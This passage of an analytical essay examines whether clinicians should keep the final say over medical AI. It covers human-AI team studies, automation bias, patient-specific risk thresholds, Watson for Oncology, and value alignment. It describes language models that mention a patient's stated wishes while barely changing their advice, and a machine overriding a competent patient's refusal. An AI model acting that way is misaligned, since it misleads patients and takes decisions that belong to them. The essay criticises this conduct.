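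Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered Wachter in September 2026, and he published their response as the last word in the exchange in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), with a preface on their remaining disagreements. He agrees that AI will learn to summarize the problem in a messy real case accurately, which many doctors had considered a distinctly human skill. He still finds them too optimistic about technology and thinks they neglect what patients will continue to want from doctors besides diagnosis and choice of treatment. A week later, Emanuel and Baker-Butler repeated their forecast in an opinion article, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*. By then, they and Wachter disagreed mostly about how much of medicine consists of such tasks.

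### Experiments that pair doctors with machines

Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* describes an analysis of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Clinicians who used AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians who did not, which shows that a machine can improve a doctor's decision. But on average, the teams of clinicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone, so the analysis does not show that a doctor's check generally improves the machine's decision. Fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the machine alone, and some did worse.

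*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which summarises the same analysis, reports that teams did better when clinicians considered the machine's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the machine handed the case to the other. A doctor who only approves a finished order is closer to the second arrangement.

Adam Rodman, a physician who studies AI, helped run two experiments on doctors' use of chatbots. Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025) describes the first, in which doctors with ChatGPT solved cases no better than doctors without it, and the chatbot alone was more accurate than either group. epocrates reports similar results from a study that the *JAMA* essay cites, with a median score of 92 percent for GPT-4 alone and 76 percent for physicians using it. In the second experiment, Rodman's team told some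 doctors to read the AI's opinion before analysing the case, and others to form a working diagnosis before asking for the AI's opinion. Both groups were more accurate than doctors working alone. But when the chatbot gave its opinion after the doctor, it often anchored its analysis on the doctor's diagnosis despite instructions to ignore it, so its agreement was poor evidence that the doctor was right.

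Doctors can also give a machine too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School on a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The software outperformed 78 percent of them by one standard measure of accuracy, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the software's answers too little weight. The software helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure. When the software was unsure, its suggestions made the radiologists' performance worse.

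People might get better at using these systems with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and argues that their pessimistic conclusion arises from experiments designed with too little attention to human learning. Doctors who never find out which of their overrides were mistakes have no obvious way to make fewer such mistakes. Hospitals that want better review could start by telling doctors how their overrides turned out.

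There is also good evidence that doctors know things that machines miss. Researchers who analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups of AI models outperformed 85 percent of human diagnosticians on average. But analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that humans often knew the correct diagnosis when the AI failed, and that adding a single model to a group of people, or a person to a group of models, substantially improved the results. The researchers simulated these groups by combining separate diagnoses, so no doctor reviewed a machine's answer and decided whether to keep it. A hospital could use doctors' knowledge in a similar way by collecting the doctor's opinion independently and sending disagreements to a third reader, so that neither the doctor nor the machine automatically makes the final decision.

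### Trials with patients

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored every mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, with the software's marks available to them.

Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings, and the false-positive rate was almost the same. Finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved, because some of them might never have caused harm. In the follow-up, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval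 cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the researchers' standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse.

MASAI shows that software can do much of a second radiologist's work. It does not show what the remaining radiologist contributed, because every mammogram was read by at least one radiologist and there was no software-only group for comparison. The trial could have succeeded whether the radiologists corrected many of the software's errors or none.

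In a 2026 trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, clinicians who received advice from a language model recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failure, the main outcome, did not fall significantly. Ranji cites the trial as an example of a better process without a better outcome. This may be because many illnesses in primary care clear up whatever the clinician writes down, or because a correct diagnosis does not help a patient who can't get the medicine. The trial tested clinicians working with AI, so it counts against the teams Ranji wants to protect at least as much as it counts against autonomous machines.

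In one trial cited in the *JAMA* paper, a machine dealt with real patients more directly. People with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose physicians adjusted it. This is impressive, but adjusting the dose of one drug towards a measurable target is much easier than finding the cause of a cough.

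To measure what a doctor's check adds, researchers would need to compare the same machine with and without the check on real patients and track their outcomes. None of these three trials did so, and such evidence is rare elsewhere. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits for human–AI teams, but the researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task.

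### Automation bias and deskilling

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to put mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

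The very experienced radiologists corrected about 46 percent of the machine's errors and departed from about 18 percent of its right answers, which gives rough values for *c* and *o*. At those rates, their review would improve decisions only if the machine was right less than about 72 percent of the time. That figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary practice, because radiologists can disagree about the exact category and still recommend the same next step. But the results do show that the same doctors can trust a machine too much when it is wrong and too little when it is right.

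Using the machine may make doctors less skilled at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced software for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of these patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, they would presumably also become worse at noticing what the software had missed.

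Automation bias lowers both *c* and *o*, because a doctor who accepts more of the machine's answers lets through more errors and overrides fewer correct diagnoses. Deskilling also lowers *c*, but it can raise *o* if doctors keep overriding the machine as their own judgement gets worse. The invented figures below show these effects for a machine that is right 90 percent of the time.

| Reviewing doctor | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct answers overridden (*o*) | Final accuracy |
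|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor in the first example | 30% | 5% | 88.5% |
| The same doctor with more automation bias | 15% | 2.5% | 89.3% |
| The same doctor after losing skill | 20% | 7% | 85.7% |
| A doctor who approves everything | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| A skilled and selective doctor | 60% | 2% | 94.2% |

Automation bias improves the results of the first doctor, who was doing more harm than good, but it would hurt the skilled doctor's patients. If the skilled doctor caught only 30 percent of errors and wrongly overrode 1 percent of correct answers, accuracy would drop from 94.2 to 92.1 percent. Telling all doctors to be more sceptical of the machine could therefore backfire, since it would probably raise *o* as well as *c*.

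Doctors also find it harder to stay vigilant as machines improve. A doctor reviewing a machine that is right 98 percent of the time sees an error about once in 50 cases. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that, according to Wachter, the legal scholar Michelle Mello asked whether it is fair to rely on a physician to catch the machine's mistake after it has been right the last 20 times. She was partly concerned that the physician would be blamed, but the physician is also less likely to catch the mistake.

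### What one doctor can realistically check

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. In *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, May 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues call this a flawed solution because it assumes that clinicians, who already work at the limits of their time and attention, can reliably detect the errors of complex systems while also caring for patients.

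Toro-Tobon and colleagues give the example of a specialist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while the software flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the software's answer could lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking a missed cancer. The specialist may well be right, but agreeing with the software takes less effort. In a busy clinic, that could lower *c* however skilled the specialist is.

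Rajpurkar proposes that software read the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. This would spare them from reviewing hundreds of answers that are almost certainly right. However, software can be confident and wrong, and nobody would review those cases before the result took effect. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, add that automating the easy cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones and could erode their expertise. They did not measure this effect, but it is plausible because radiologists learn what a normal X-ray looks like by reading many of them.

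### How far error correction can justify the final say

Error correction is often a good reason to keep a doctor's check on the systems that hospitals use now. Many of these systems have not been shown to outperform doctors in the clinics where they are used, and Axis Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently* reports that poorly performing tools made radiologists less accurate. A hospital that has not tested its software locally has little basis for removing the check.

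The case for the check is strongest when the doctor has information that the machine wasn't given. Suppose the software clears the woman's X-ray, but she tells her doctor that she has lost weight and coughed up blood. If the doctor orders a CT scan anyway, that override doesn't require the doctor to read X-rays better than the software. Overrides based on new facts are more likely to be right than overrides based on a different impression of the same image. A hospital could encourage the first kind by asking doctors to record any facts the machine wasn't given, although it could also enter those facts and run the machine again.

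Error correction cannot justify a permanent right to overrule the machine. If a hospital found that most of its doctors' overrides were wrong, and that the errors the doctors caught were no worse than those they introduced, concern for accuracy would be a reason against the check. Hospitals can also correct errors in other ways, such as regular audits, a second system or independent readings by doctors. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during a power cut or a cyberattack. But a hospital could maintain those skills without having doctors approve every diagnosis.

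All of this concerns the clinician's authority over the diagnosis. If the woman declines a CT scan that both the machine and her doctor recommend, her refusal does not count towards *o*, because she is not disputing what the X-ray shows.

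## The value judgements inside a diagnosis

Choosing a decision threshold means weighing false alarms against missed cases, and two patients with identical scans can reasonably disagree about the right balance. Their disagreement is a reason to involve humans even if the machine's probabilities are perfect.

### When a 10 percent risk is enough for a biopsy

Let *H* be the harm of a false alarm, compared with leaving a healthy person alone. Let *M* be the harm of a missed case, compared with finding the disease now. If the patient's probability of disease is *p*, a biopsy has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*, because it turns out to be a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*. Doing nothing has an expected harm of *pM*. The biopsy is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which happens when *p* is above this threshold:

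*p*\* = *H*/(*H* + *M*)

Only the ratio of the two harms matters. Suppose two patients each have a lung nodule with a 10 percent chance of being cancer. The first lost her brother to a cancer that doctors found late, and she considers a miss 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The second has weak lungs and dreads the procedure, so he considers a miss only 5 times as bad. In the table, one false alarm (an unnecessary biopsy) is one unit of harm.

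| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a miss | 20 | 5 |
| Threshold for a biopsy | 1/21, or 4.8% | 1/6, or 16.7% |
| Total harm if 100 such patients all have a biopsy | 90 | 90 |
| Total harm if none of the 100 does | 200 | 50 |
| Better choice at 10% risk | Biopsy | No biopsy |

Neither patient has misunderstood the evidence, and a slightly better estimate would not make them agree. They would make the same choice only if the estimate fell below 4.8 percent or rose above 16.7 percent. More accurate machines should produce fewer estimates between those two figures, so the disagreement will matter for fewer patients, though it will still matter for those whose results remain unclear.

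The formula can also be used to work out the value judgement implied by a threshold. A hospital that orders biopsies once the estimated risk of cancer reaches 10 percent is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone there has considered that ratio.

A threshold can also determine whether a patient has a disease. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy who is short for his age and whose growth hormone peaks at 8 in a standard test. US doctors count a peak above 10 as normal, while many other countries use 7, so the same result can support a diagnosis of deficiency in one country but not in another. Yu and colleagues attribute at least as much of the controversy over treating him to differing views of the risks and benefits as to the threshold. The boy may think two extra centimetres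 are worth two years of daily injections, but his doctor or insurer may disagree.

Values can also affect the estimate itself. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting a common equation for kidney function according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to improve accuracy, but hospitals objected that it could delay Black patients' access to transplants, and a national task force recommended a version without it. Developers of any such tool choose which errors to reduce and for whom. Still, whether a nodule is cancer does not depend on anyone's preferences, and the patient's values have their clearest role in deciding what to do about a given probability.

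### Asking patients how they weigh the risks

In some diagnostic software, the developer picks the threshold, and the doctor may see neither the threshold nor the probability. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes a proposal by the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors, who argue that the threshold should instead reflect each patient's values.

Under the proposal, patients would fill in a short questionnaire before a scan, much as investors do before a financial adviser recommends a fund. It might ask whether they would rather risk a missed cancer or complications from surgery on a harmless tumour. Creel and her co-authors support two ways of using the answers. The doctor could see the machine's probability and apply a threshold that suits the patient, or the machine could combine the probability with the answers and make a recommendation for the doctor to accept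 or overturn.

These thresholds would have to be set carefully. Stanford HAI gives the example of a threshold of 90 percent or more for a patient who is averse to treatment. The formula implies that this patient considers an unnecessary procedure at least nine times as bad as a missed cancer. Few people who want to avoid surgery would weigh the two that way, so a questionnaire that assigned them such a threshold would misrepresent their preferences.

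In *Survey of patient advocacy groups regarding the use of AI*, Birch, Creel and colleagues (2021) surveyed members of advocacy groups linked to three US universities. Most respondents accepted some use of AI in cancer screening, but only if a human also read the scan, and they resisted leaving the decision to a machine alone. Most also worried that a doctor or an algorithm might hide uncertainty about their scan, or handle it without considering what they wanted. The worry about their wishes being ignored applies as much to a doctor who follows a fixed rule as to software.

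Members of advocacy groups may not be typical patients, but a larger survey found similar reluctance. The Radiological Society of North America reports that fewer than 5 percent of respondents were comfortable with AI alone interpreting their screening mammogram. These surveys are good evidence of what patients would trust now, but they cannot show whether a human reader makes the decision fit patients' values better. People's comfort with AI interpreting scans alone could also change as they get used to the idea.

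A questionnaire also has practical limits. The wording of a question can change the answer, and many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, in which screening finds a real cancer that would never have caused harm. Some have no settled preference, so the hospital still needs a default threshold. Others who usually avoid tests may want to be cautious this time, and the system has to let them say so.

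One patient's values cannot settle every threshold either. If her long cough might be tuberculosis, a missed case could harm the people she lives with, and she has no right to discount that harm on their behalf. A very low threshold for CT scans could delay someone else's scan. But when the decision is whether to biopsy her own lung, she bears most of the harm from either mistake, which is a strong reason to use her weighting.

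### The dispute over Watson for Oncology

The same problem arises when a machine ranks treatments. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted cancer treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. Oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it, and it ranked the options by disease-free survival, the time patients live without the cancer returning.

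Survival figures alone do not determine which treatment is better for a patient. Suppose one treatment gives a patient 14 months on average, with severe side effects, and another gives 11 months with hardly any. A ranking by survival would put the first treatment on top. But if the patient thinks a month with severe side effects is worth 70 percent of a good month, she would value the first treatment at 9.8 good months and prefer the second. If she thinks it is worth 90 percent, she would value the first at 12.6 good months and prefer it.

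McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, argues that Watson's ranking therefore threatened to bring back paternalism. It applied the same values to every patient, and nothing encouraged doctors or patients to notice that it depended on values, so they might think the computer had worked out the right answer. In her view, patients' own priorities should determine the ranking from the start, and it would not be enough for patients to bring them up after seeing the list.

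Her remedy is "value-flexible" design, in which the system ranks the options according to the individual patient's goals. In the example, the patient would say how she feels about side effects before the system put either treatment first. McDougall thinks such a system could even improve on ordinary care by prompting doctors and patients to discuss goals they often leave unspoken.

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) calls the risk "machine paternalism" and extends it to any system that ranks treatments, since ranking requires some measure of what counts as better. But it considers value-flexible design unnecessary as long as doctors understand what the system is designed to achieve and talk to patients about what matters to them. This could work if the doctor has time and a clear account of the system's goals, but it would not help much if the doctor has neither. A system that let patients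 enter their own priorities would depend less on both.

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci makes three objections to McDougall's argument. One is that she confuses AI with machine learning, and Watson is only the latter. He thinks the word "AI" makes the system sound more threatening than it is. He may be right about that, but her argument does not depend on the word, because a printed chart that ranked treatments by survival would contain the same value judgement.

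Di Nucci also argues that McDougall underestimates how well machines could personalise care. He says a system that can process huge amounts of data should be better able than an overworked oncologist to account for a patient's values. He may be right about what machines could do, but this supports McDougall's remedy more than it undermines her criticism, because she had asked for such a system and Watson was not one. In her reply, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) says she sees both risks and opportunities in these systems and rejects his description of her as a prophet of technological doom.

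His most important objection is that Watson gives advice and does not make decisions. He argues that patients should take part in the decision but need not influence the evidence. He even worries that including their values in the calculation would make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

A ranked list of treatments falls between evidence and a decision, though the distinction between the two is sound. The survival figures for each treatment are evidence, but putting the longest survival first is a judgement about what matters. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela acknowledge in a later chapter, *Ethics of medical AI*, that Watson supports doctors partly by producing its own answer to their question, and that its influence could range from very little to full control. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms were also formally receiving only advice.

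*The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Gundersen and Bærøe, 2022) examines a view close to Di Nucci's, that a machine's output is ordinary medical evidence and a responsible doctor handles the ethical questions. Gundersen and Bærøe reply that shared decision-making requires doctors to understand the benefits, harms and trade-offs well enough to explain them. For example, a doctor who does not know that a system ranks treatments by survival cannot tell a patient that the ranking ignores nausea.

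Di Nucci's worry about opacity is still a good reason to be careful about how a value-flexible system presents its results. If it blended survival, side effects and the patient's preferences into a single score, nobody could easily check whether a low score came from the evidence or from a misunderstanding of what she wanted. The system could avoid this by showing the estimates for each treatment first, then the ranking, and then the weights behind it. Keeping the evidence separate from the ranking can satisfy both McDougall, who is right that the patient's values should shape the ranking, and Di Nucci, who is right that they should not affect the evidence.

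### The values in language models' advice

Watson ranked treatments by a measure that its users could look up. Language models have no such stated measure, so researchers have to infer a model's values from its advice.

For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, the choice is between holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily and discharging them. Each dilemma includes the wishes of the patient or the person speaking for them. Twelve language models answered every dilemma ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each one once.

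The researchers had labelled how each option affects four standard values in medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They used a regression to estimate the weights on these values that would best explain a model's or a doctor's choices, and scaled the four weights to add up to 100 percent. Autonomy's weight was 43.7 percent for the physicians as a group, and between 6.1 and 12.8 percent for four models (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro). The other eight models were no further from the physicians' overall profile than most individual physicians were.

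The models were also very consistent, with the median model giving the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of the dilemmas. The physicians often disagreed with one another, and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas no more than 70 percent of them chose the same option. This contrast arises partly from comparing one model with 25 people, since a single doctor would probably also give the same answer if asked ten times. The difference matters when a health system uses one model for everybody. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can look for another doctor, but a second clinic might use the same model.

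These weights are rough. When other physicians relabelled the options, the full order of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models, although the models whose weights differed most from the physicians' mostly remained the same. The physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic medical centres, and newer versions have since replaced many of the models. The study gives good reason to test a model's priorities before using it, but it does not establish how much weight any current model gives autonomy.

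A low weight on autonomy might matter less if models changed their advice when patients said what they wanted. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this in 104 trials with four models and 13 conditions for the patient's stated values. Every answer acknowledged those values, but the recommendations shifted only modestly, by 0.13 to 0.27 on Basu's sensitivity index. Chandak and colleagues found something similar. When they reversed the value-laden sentences in their dilemmas, three models changed their recommendation 23 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the researchers repeated the same question.

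Models should not change their advice every time a patient states a preference, because sometimes the medical reasons are stronger. The more worrying result is that their answers mention the patient's wishes whether or not those wishes make much difference to the recommendation. Someone who tells a chatbot that she wants to avoid surgery could receive a sympathetic paragraph about her preference, then nearly the same recommendation she would have got anyway, with no easy way of knowing this.

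Developers can change a model's values, but they must decide whose values it should have. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked several older models which of two patients should receive a kidney, and compared their choices with those of people in earlier studies. People chose the less popular option 17.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.24 to 6.19 percent for the models. Further training on a small set of human decisions brought the models closer to the public's choices. That could help in allocating scarce organs, where a common standard makes sense. For the two patients with nodules, a model trained to match the public's average threshold would still be wrong for at least one of them.

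A hospital could at least find out which priorities are built into a model before adopting it. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a proposal by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School and colleagues for labels that would reveal these priorities. A doctor might learn from a label that a model tends to favour aggressive treatment, but would still have to ask what the patient prefers.

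### Doctors also misjudge what patients want

These models should be compared with a doctor who sometimes misjudges what the patient wants. Writing in *The BMJ* in 2012, Albert Mulley and colleagues cited a study in which doctors believed that 71 percent of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7 percent of the patients did. A doctor who acted on that belief without asking could recommend the wrong operation to many women, even if every diagnosis was correct.

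That study measured what doctors believed about patients in general, and a doctor can correct a mistaken belief by asking the patient. But McDougall acknowledges that few clinicians consistently try to involve patients in decisions, and that even fewer adjust care to their preferences. Chandak and colleagues' physicians also disagreed after reading the same statement of the patient's wishes, which suggests that the advice a patient gets depends partly on which doctor she sees.

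A machine might be better at finding out what patients want, mainly because it has more time. Yu and colleagues describe established ways of measuring how people value states of health. In one, the standard gamble, a person chooses between living with a condition for certain and taking a gamble that brings either normal health or death. The interviewer changes the odds until the person has no preference. Someone who is indifferent when the chance of normal health is 85 percent values life with the condition at 0.85, on a scale where death is 0 and normal health is 1. These interviews are slow, and the answers can depend on how the interviewer frames the question.

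Software could present the same question in several ways and flag conflicting answers. For the biopsy, one version could be how many people the patient would be willing to send for an unnecessary biopsy to find one cancer. An answer of 20 corresponds to a threshold of 4.8 percent, and an answer of 5 to 16.7 percent. The software could then show her what each threshold would mean for her and let her change her mind.

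It is unclear whether this would work better than a conversation with a doctor. People leave out important details when they describe symptoms to chatbots, and they may do the same when they describe their fears and hopes. A machine could also influence the preferences it is supposed to record, as a doctor can. Results from Basu and from Chandak and colleagues suggest that a model could record a preference correctly and then give it too little weight.

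Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose judging such systems by value-congruence, which is whether the treatment a patient ends up with matches her values. Researchers already use this measure for patient decision aids. They could randomly assign patients to discuss their priorities with a doctor, a machine or both, and compare how often the resulting decisions match the patients' values.

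### Who has to bring the patient's values in

The threshold argument shows that a good decision about a biopsy needs both a probability and a weighting of the possible mistakes. The weighting should usually come from the patient, but it doesn't have to pass through a clinician. The patient could give it to a nurse, write it on a form or tell the software directly.

A clinician may still be the best person to help her work it out. The first patient's fear of a late diagnosis might come from a misunderstanding about her brother's illness, which a doctor who knows the family could notice but a questionnaire would not reveal. Patients also say they want a human involved, and they may not give honest answers to a system they distrust. These are good reasons to offer a clinician's help, but they could weaken if machines became better at this work and patients came to trust them.

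Under this argument, the clinician also has no special authority over the probability. Suppose the machine estimates a 10 percent chance of cancer and the patient does not want a biopsy if the chance is below 16.7 percent. A doctor who orders one anyway because most people would want it has replaced the patient's values with someone else's. The doctor could avoid this by asking the patient, but knowing her values does not by itself entitle a doctor or a machine to choose for her.

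## Why a machine with the right values could still go against a patient's wishes

Suppose a hospital has a machine that diagnoses accurately and weighs survival, comfort and independence just as the patient does when she thinks calmly. It could still act against her wishes, because what a person wants on a particular day is not always what her values support. If her wishes that day should take priority, even this machine should not make the final decision about her care.

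### Six targets for alignment

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to act as people want it to, or as they ought to want it to. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that their definitions of alignment vary widely and are often shallow. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel made the idea more precise by distinguishing six targets a designer could aim for. The table applies them to the woman with the seven-week cough. In this invented continuation of her case, a scan has found a suspicious nodule, and she has just told the machine to cancel her biopsy.

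| Target | What the machine does | Her case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do, taken literally | It cancels the biopsy. |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by the instruction | It moves the biopsy to next month, because she meant "not before my daughter's wedding". |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows that she prefers | It books nothing, because she has skipped most hospital appointments for ten years. |
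| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | It keeps the biopsy, because she refused only out of a mistaken belief that biopsies always spread cancer. |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | It keeps the biopsy, because early treatment would probably add years to her life. |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | It keeps or cancels the biopsy, depending on whether she cares more about a long life or about staying out of hospital. |

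Instructions, intentions and revealed preferences all come from things a patient has said or done. A machine that looks beyond them may keep an appointment she asked it to cancel. Gabriel has good reasons for looking beyond them. People sometimes want things that harm them, because they lack information or have an addiction, and people who have never had much may have learned not to hope for more. But he doesn't think informed preferences are enough either, since a well-informed person can still want to harm herself or someone else. He favours principles that combine several of these targets.

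Philosophers often call informed preferences "idealised", because nobody is ever fully informed and perfectly clear-headed. A value-aligned machine is one whose choices follow the values of the people it serves. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a common assumption among people who try to build such machines, which is that preferences are values in concrete form, so a machine that matches people's preferences also has their values. Philosophers increasingly doubt this. A patient, for example, may value her life above almost everything else and still want the hospital to leave her alone this week.

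### The argument, step by step

1. A value-aligned machine does what the patient's values support.
2. What the patient wants in a particular situation can differ from what her values support.
3. A value-aligned machine with the final say will therefore sometimes act against what she wants.
4. A competent patient's wish about her own care is binding, even when it is unwise.
5. The final say over her care must therefore stay with a human.

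This argument is a reconstruction that combines claims from different debates. Gabriel defends the claim that people's choices can differ systematically from what is good for them, and the philosophers Li describes doubt that preferences simply express values. The authority of a competent patient's wishes is a standard principle of medical ethics, and *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article mainly about children, calls it the key principle for adults who have the capacity to decide. These claims don't settle whether a human or a machine should have the final say. To conclude that a human should, the argument must also assume that patients could not rely on a machine with the final say to follow their wishes.

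The most contentious claim is that a patient's wish is binding even when it is unwise. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes soft paternalism, which means acting against the wishes of a patient whose capacity or information is reduced, from hard paternalism, which means overriding the judgement of a competent and informed one. Suppose the woman refuses the biopsy because she thinks it will spread the cancer. Her doctor or the machine can tell her that this is very unlikely. If she then changes her mind, nobody has overridden her. If she understands and still refuses, going ahead would be hard paternalism, even if every other well-informed person in her position would accept the biopsy.

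One reason to let a patient refuse a procedure is that she has to live with the result. Another is that if she lost her authority whenever she made a mistake, she would only have authority to agree with the experts. Some patients do refuse in a panic and regret it within a week, and a missed cancer can kill. That is a good reason to slow down, ask again and offer her a conversation with someone who has had the procedure, but it doesn't show that anyone else should decide if she still says no. Someone who thinks a better outcome always matters more than the patient's say will reject this whole argument.

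The argument is strongest when a patient refuses something or chooses among options that doctors are willing to provide, since patients can't insist on a treatment their doctor considers harmful.

### Two men with the same tumour

In an article republished by NDTV, Andrew Parsons, a doctor at the University of Virginia who studies how doctors choose treatments, gives the example of Marcus and Tomás, both 68, who each have a slow-growing cancer confined to the prostate. They can have surgery or radiation now, at the risk of urinary incontinence and changes in sexual function. Or they can have regular tests and biopsies, and start treatment only if the tumour grows. Parsons cites a study that followed men with early-stage prostate cancer for 15 years. Fewer than 3 in 100 died of the cancer whichever option they chose, but it was about twice as likely to spread in men who chose monitoring.

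Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear the thought of leaving a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which is a more immediate threat than the tumour, and he has seen a friend come out of radiation diminished. He is relieved when his doctor recommends monitoring.

Parsons uses the two men to show that a diagnosis doesn't determine what to do next. They illustrate differing values less clearly, because heart failure is a medical fact that an accurate machine would take into account. Tomás's illness, values and wish all favour monitoring, so a value-aligned machine would probably agree with him.

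Marcus's case is harder. Suppose the cancer spreads in 5 of 100 men like him after treatment and in 10 of 100 under monitoring, and that treatment leaves 20 of 100 with lasting side effects. These figures are invented, but they keep the two-to-one ratio. Marcus considers spread three times as bad as the side effects, so each man with side effects counts as one unit of harm and each man whose cancer spreads counts as three. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody in the monitoring group has treatment later.

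| Per 100 men like Marcus | Treatment now | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer spreads | 5 | 10 |
| Lasting side effects | 20 | 0 |
| Total harm from spread and side effects | 35 | 30 |
| Total harm if worry about an untreated cancer adds 0.1 per man | 35 | 40 |

Monitoring does less harm if the machine counts only medical outcomes, but treatment does less if it also counts Marcus's worry. The machine can't choose between them from the figures alone. Perhaps a calmer, fully informed Marcus would stop worrying about a cancer that will probably never kill him. A machine that followed his idealised preferences would then choose monitoring. But the actual Marcus, who has to live with the decision, does worry and has asked for treatment. If that machine had the final say, it would deny him a treatment that his doctors are willing to give and that Parsons considers reasonable.

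### Where values and wishes come apart

The machine's choice differs from Marcus's because of idealisation, the step from what he wants to what he would want with full information and a clear head. *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 150 people in the United States about hypothetical AI systems for driving cars and allocating kidneys. More than a quarter called it essential that the AI decide much as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter called it very desirable. Over half also rated a way of adjusting the AI's reasoning as essential or very desirable. Apparently many people like the idea of a machine that idealises their judgement, provided they can correct it. Neither scenario involved the participants' own medical care, where they might want more control.

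Improving the machine doesn't remove this divergence. The better it predicts what an ideally rational Marcus would want, the more reason it has to be confident when it disregards what the actual Marcus says.

A machine that serves many patients may have learned its values from many people, and the average of those values may not match any one person's. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three ways of giving AI shared values: crowdsourcing, training on people's ratings of its answers, and "constitutional AI", which trains a model to follow written principles. According to a summary by their research group, MINT (*Paper in AI & Society*, 2025), they argue that none of these sufficiently justifies a morally controversial answer when people reasonably disagree.

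Suppose 60 of 100 men in Marcus's position would choose monitoring and 40 would choose treatment. A machine that followed the majority would go against 40 of them. If it learned each man's values and predicted his choice correctly nine times out of ten, it would go against 10. Asking each man would do better than either method. But designers can reduce the errors that come from pooling patients' preferences, and a machine that had the individual patient's values would not make those errors.

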